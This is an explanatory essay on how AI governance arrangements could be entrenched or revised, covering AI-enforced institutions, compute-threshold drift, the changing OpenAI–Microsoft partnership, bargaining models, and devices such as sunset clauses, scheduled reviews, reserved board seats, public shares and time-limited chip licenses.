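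The institution would then need staff that followed the instructions. AI systems could interpret the instructions, and the institution could test those systems in simulated situations and replace any that drifted with a fresh copy of the original. The same system could fill every post indefinitely, so the institution would not need successors. Finally, the institution would need to defend itself. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could prevent rebellions, and it could keep copies in many places so that no single disaster destroyed them all.

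Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They assume that AI systems are at least as capable as people at nearly all the relevant work, and that there is a way to make them reliably follow the intent of their instructions. Developers cannot yet guarantee that reliability. If they got the systems' goals slightly wrong, storing those goals perfectly would preserve the mistake.

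The founders would also fail to foresee many questions. A rule that gives every citizen one vote does not settle what to do if someone can copy a digital mind a million times. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could work out what the founders would have wanted, perhaps by consulting digital emulations of their brains. That would help only if the founders had a settled view, and people often have none on new questions.

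The assumption of overwhelming power seems the most doubtful, at least at first. If several states had comparable AI systems, no single state could set permanent terms for everyone, although together they might build machines to enforce a treaty. Founders could also choose instructions that allow later change, such as a permanent requirement to hold free elections.

A more modest kind of automated enforcement could arrive much sooner. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a government office renews their digital licenses. Such chips could enforce a limit on training runs without many inspectors, and no local official could quietly ignore a violation. The limit would be almost impossible to change for anyone except whoever controlled the licensing system, who could change it overnight.

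### Change without repeal

Terms that nobody can repeal may still change a great deal. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, describes four ways institutions change.

| Form | What happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order that made developers report their largest training runs |
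| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules alongside the old ones | A federal law on frontier AI leaves stronger state laws in force |
| Drift | The rule stays the same but circumstances alter its effect | Better training methods let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold |
| Conversion | Officials turn an existing rule to a new purpose | The Defense Department used supply chain powers against Anthropic |

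Mahoney and Thelen expect the way a rule changes to depend on how easily its defenders can block repeal and how much freedom officials have in applying it. Biden's executive order was easy to displace because a president can revoke such an order without anyone's consent. Where defenders can block repeal, opponents are more likely to add new rules on top of the old one or leave it as it is while circumstances change.

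Conversion requires a rule that leaves room for interpretation. Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018, largely because it feared sabotage through foreign products such as Russian antivirus software. The federal appeals court in Washington read that act broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, Law360 reported. Officials could also convert the new permitting law. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the law's four authors, mainly wanted more renewable energy, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). Trump has little enthusiasm for renewable energy, and he will run the agencies that apply the law.

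Drift deserves the most attention in AI because the technology can quickly outpace a fixed rule. Several laws decide which models to cover by counting the calculations used in training. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months.

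Let C be the computing power that a dangerous ability needs today, T the legal threshold, and g the factor by which better methods reduce the requirement each year. The ability falls below the threshold after

t = log(C / T) / log(g) years.

If the ability needs twice the threshold today and g is 3, a developer could train a model with it below the threshold in about eight months. Even if it needs ten times the threshold, that would take only a little over two years. A threshold on training also doesn't account for improvements from letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers.

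The same threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more developers may cross it with models that nobody considers dangerous anymore. The law would then burden companies that lawmakers never meant to cover, while missing a newer, more efficient model that they would have wanted to inspect.

Opponents of regulation can benefit from drift just by blocking updates, without winning a repeal vote. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has since cut its value by about a third. By the arithmetic above, better methods would reduce the computing power needed for a given AI ability by about two-thirds in one year.

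### How often OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms

Large companies can rewrite a bargain quickly if both sides see an advantage. OpenAI and Microsoft have made at least four major public changes to their partnership since 2019.

| Date | Main terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2023 | Microsoft commits billions more and remains the exclusive provider |
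| January 2025 | OpenAI can use other providers for new capacity, but Microsoft has a right of first refusal |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up that right and gets about 27 percent of the new corporation |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models stop being exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider |

The gaps between these changes shrank from 42 months to 24, then nine, then six. OpenAI had few alternatives in 2019, but by 2025 other investors and cloud companies were competing for its business. The April 2026 revision also fixed OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Lawyers and journalists had discussed for years what would happen to the partnership if OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, and the revision removed much of that question's financial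 importance.

A bargaining model helps explain why the parties kept revising the agreement instead of ending it. Suppose two companies have agreed to split something worth 100 equally, but either could start a contest for all of it that would cost each of them 10. A company that expects to win with probability p would get 100p − 10 on average from the contest, so it will accept its share of 50 until p rises above 0.6. If p reaches 0.75, the contest is worth 65 to the stronger company and only 15 to the weaker one. Both would prefer a new split that gave the stronger company between 65 and 85 to a contest.

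A settlement can be easy for its signatories to change but still quite hard for everyone else. The companies can renegotiate easily because each of them gains and hardly anyone else has to consent. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware limit changes to its governance, but customers and the wider public have no similar right to reopen the contract.

### What would bring other parties back to the table

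Sometimes an accident forces a change that outsiders had failed to win. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years trying to regulate the American drug industry, especially its high prices. His bill had stalled by 1962, when news spread that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then passed a law that required companies to prove their drugs worked but left out his main proposals on prices. A serious AI accident might revive whichever safety bill legislators had already drafted. It would probably do less for proposals on who shares the gains from AI, since they would not look like a remedy.

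An election reopens only the terms that the winners have the power to change. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Voters cannot easily cancel a contract between two companies, although a legislature can regulate or tax what the companies do under it.

New developers pose a different problem because they never agreed to the original limits. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of nine in two years, many more organizations will be able to build systems that have it. The original parties could admit them, ask governments to restrain them, or abandon the agreement. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American investors with a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. An agreement among only the leading American laboratories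 would not have covered DeepSeek.

A signatory can also leave. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Three months may be much too short for an AI treaty, because a developer could complete a large training run in that time. The other parties would need enough notice to respond before the departing party gained a decisive lead.

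### Devices that keep terms open

Negotiators who expect the balance of power to change can include terms for revising the agreement later. For example, a sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft would have let the federal government override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The states would then have regained their power unless Congress acted.

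A sunset clause in a safety law would help developers instead, because they would only have to block renewal in one chamber to end the limits on them. The American ban on many semiautomatic rifles, passed in 1994, expired this way in 2004. Sunset clauses therefore work best on privileges, such as preemption of state laws or protection from lawsuits. Even then, three years may be long enough for a leading developer to gain an advantage that the states could not undo.

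A scheduled review is weaker if the reviewers can't change anything. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without passing a new law. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Members of an agreement can also give up the leverage a review provides. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a chance to demand more disarmament. In 1995 the members agreed to extend it indefinitely, in return for promises and a stronger review process. Review conferences still take place every five years, but the treaty's continuation no longer depends on them.

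Outsiders could also hold reserved seats on the body that runs an agreement. Under a 1976 law, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of German companies with more than 2,000 employees, but shareholders usually control the chair, who has a second vote if the board is tied. A union representative on an AI board would need more than a vote, such as a veto over amendments. The representative would also need independent experts, because otherwise the developer would control most of the information.

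Public ownership can provide control, money or both. In June 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. Later that year it took roughly a tenth of Intel's shares but no seat on its board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. An AI company could give the public both dividends and a veto. But a president who controlled the veto might use it for political or personal advantage, so the public might be safer if several independent bodies held the votes.

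| Device | If nobody acts | Who can enforce it | How a stronger party might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule expires | Courts, in suits by people whom the old rule affected | Get the legislature to renew the rule early |
| Scheduled review | The old rule usually stays | The reviewing body, or courts if the review is compulsory | Attend the review and refuse to change anything |
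| Reserved seat | The holder keeps the seat | The holder, through a vote or a lawsuit | Move important decisions to another body |
| Public shares | Ownership continues | Shareholders and courts | Issue new shares, or move the valuable assets elsewhere |

All these devices work only if the strongest party still obeys court orders. That can reasonably be expected while the strongest party is a company and the government is independent of it, but much less so if a president and a leading developer are acting together. A sunset clause has one advantage in that case, because officials would have to keep enforcing a rule that everyone could see had expired.

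Time-limited chip licenses could help enforce such a clause through hardware. If the licenses lapsed every six months, a developer that ignored a court would also need a way to keep its chips running. The licensing office would become extremely powerful, so renewal could require two digital keys, one held by the government and the other by a body that the legislature appoints.
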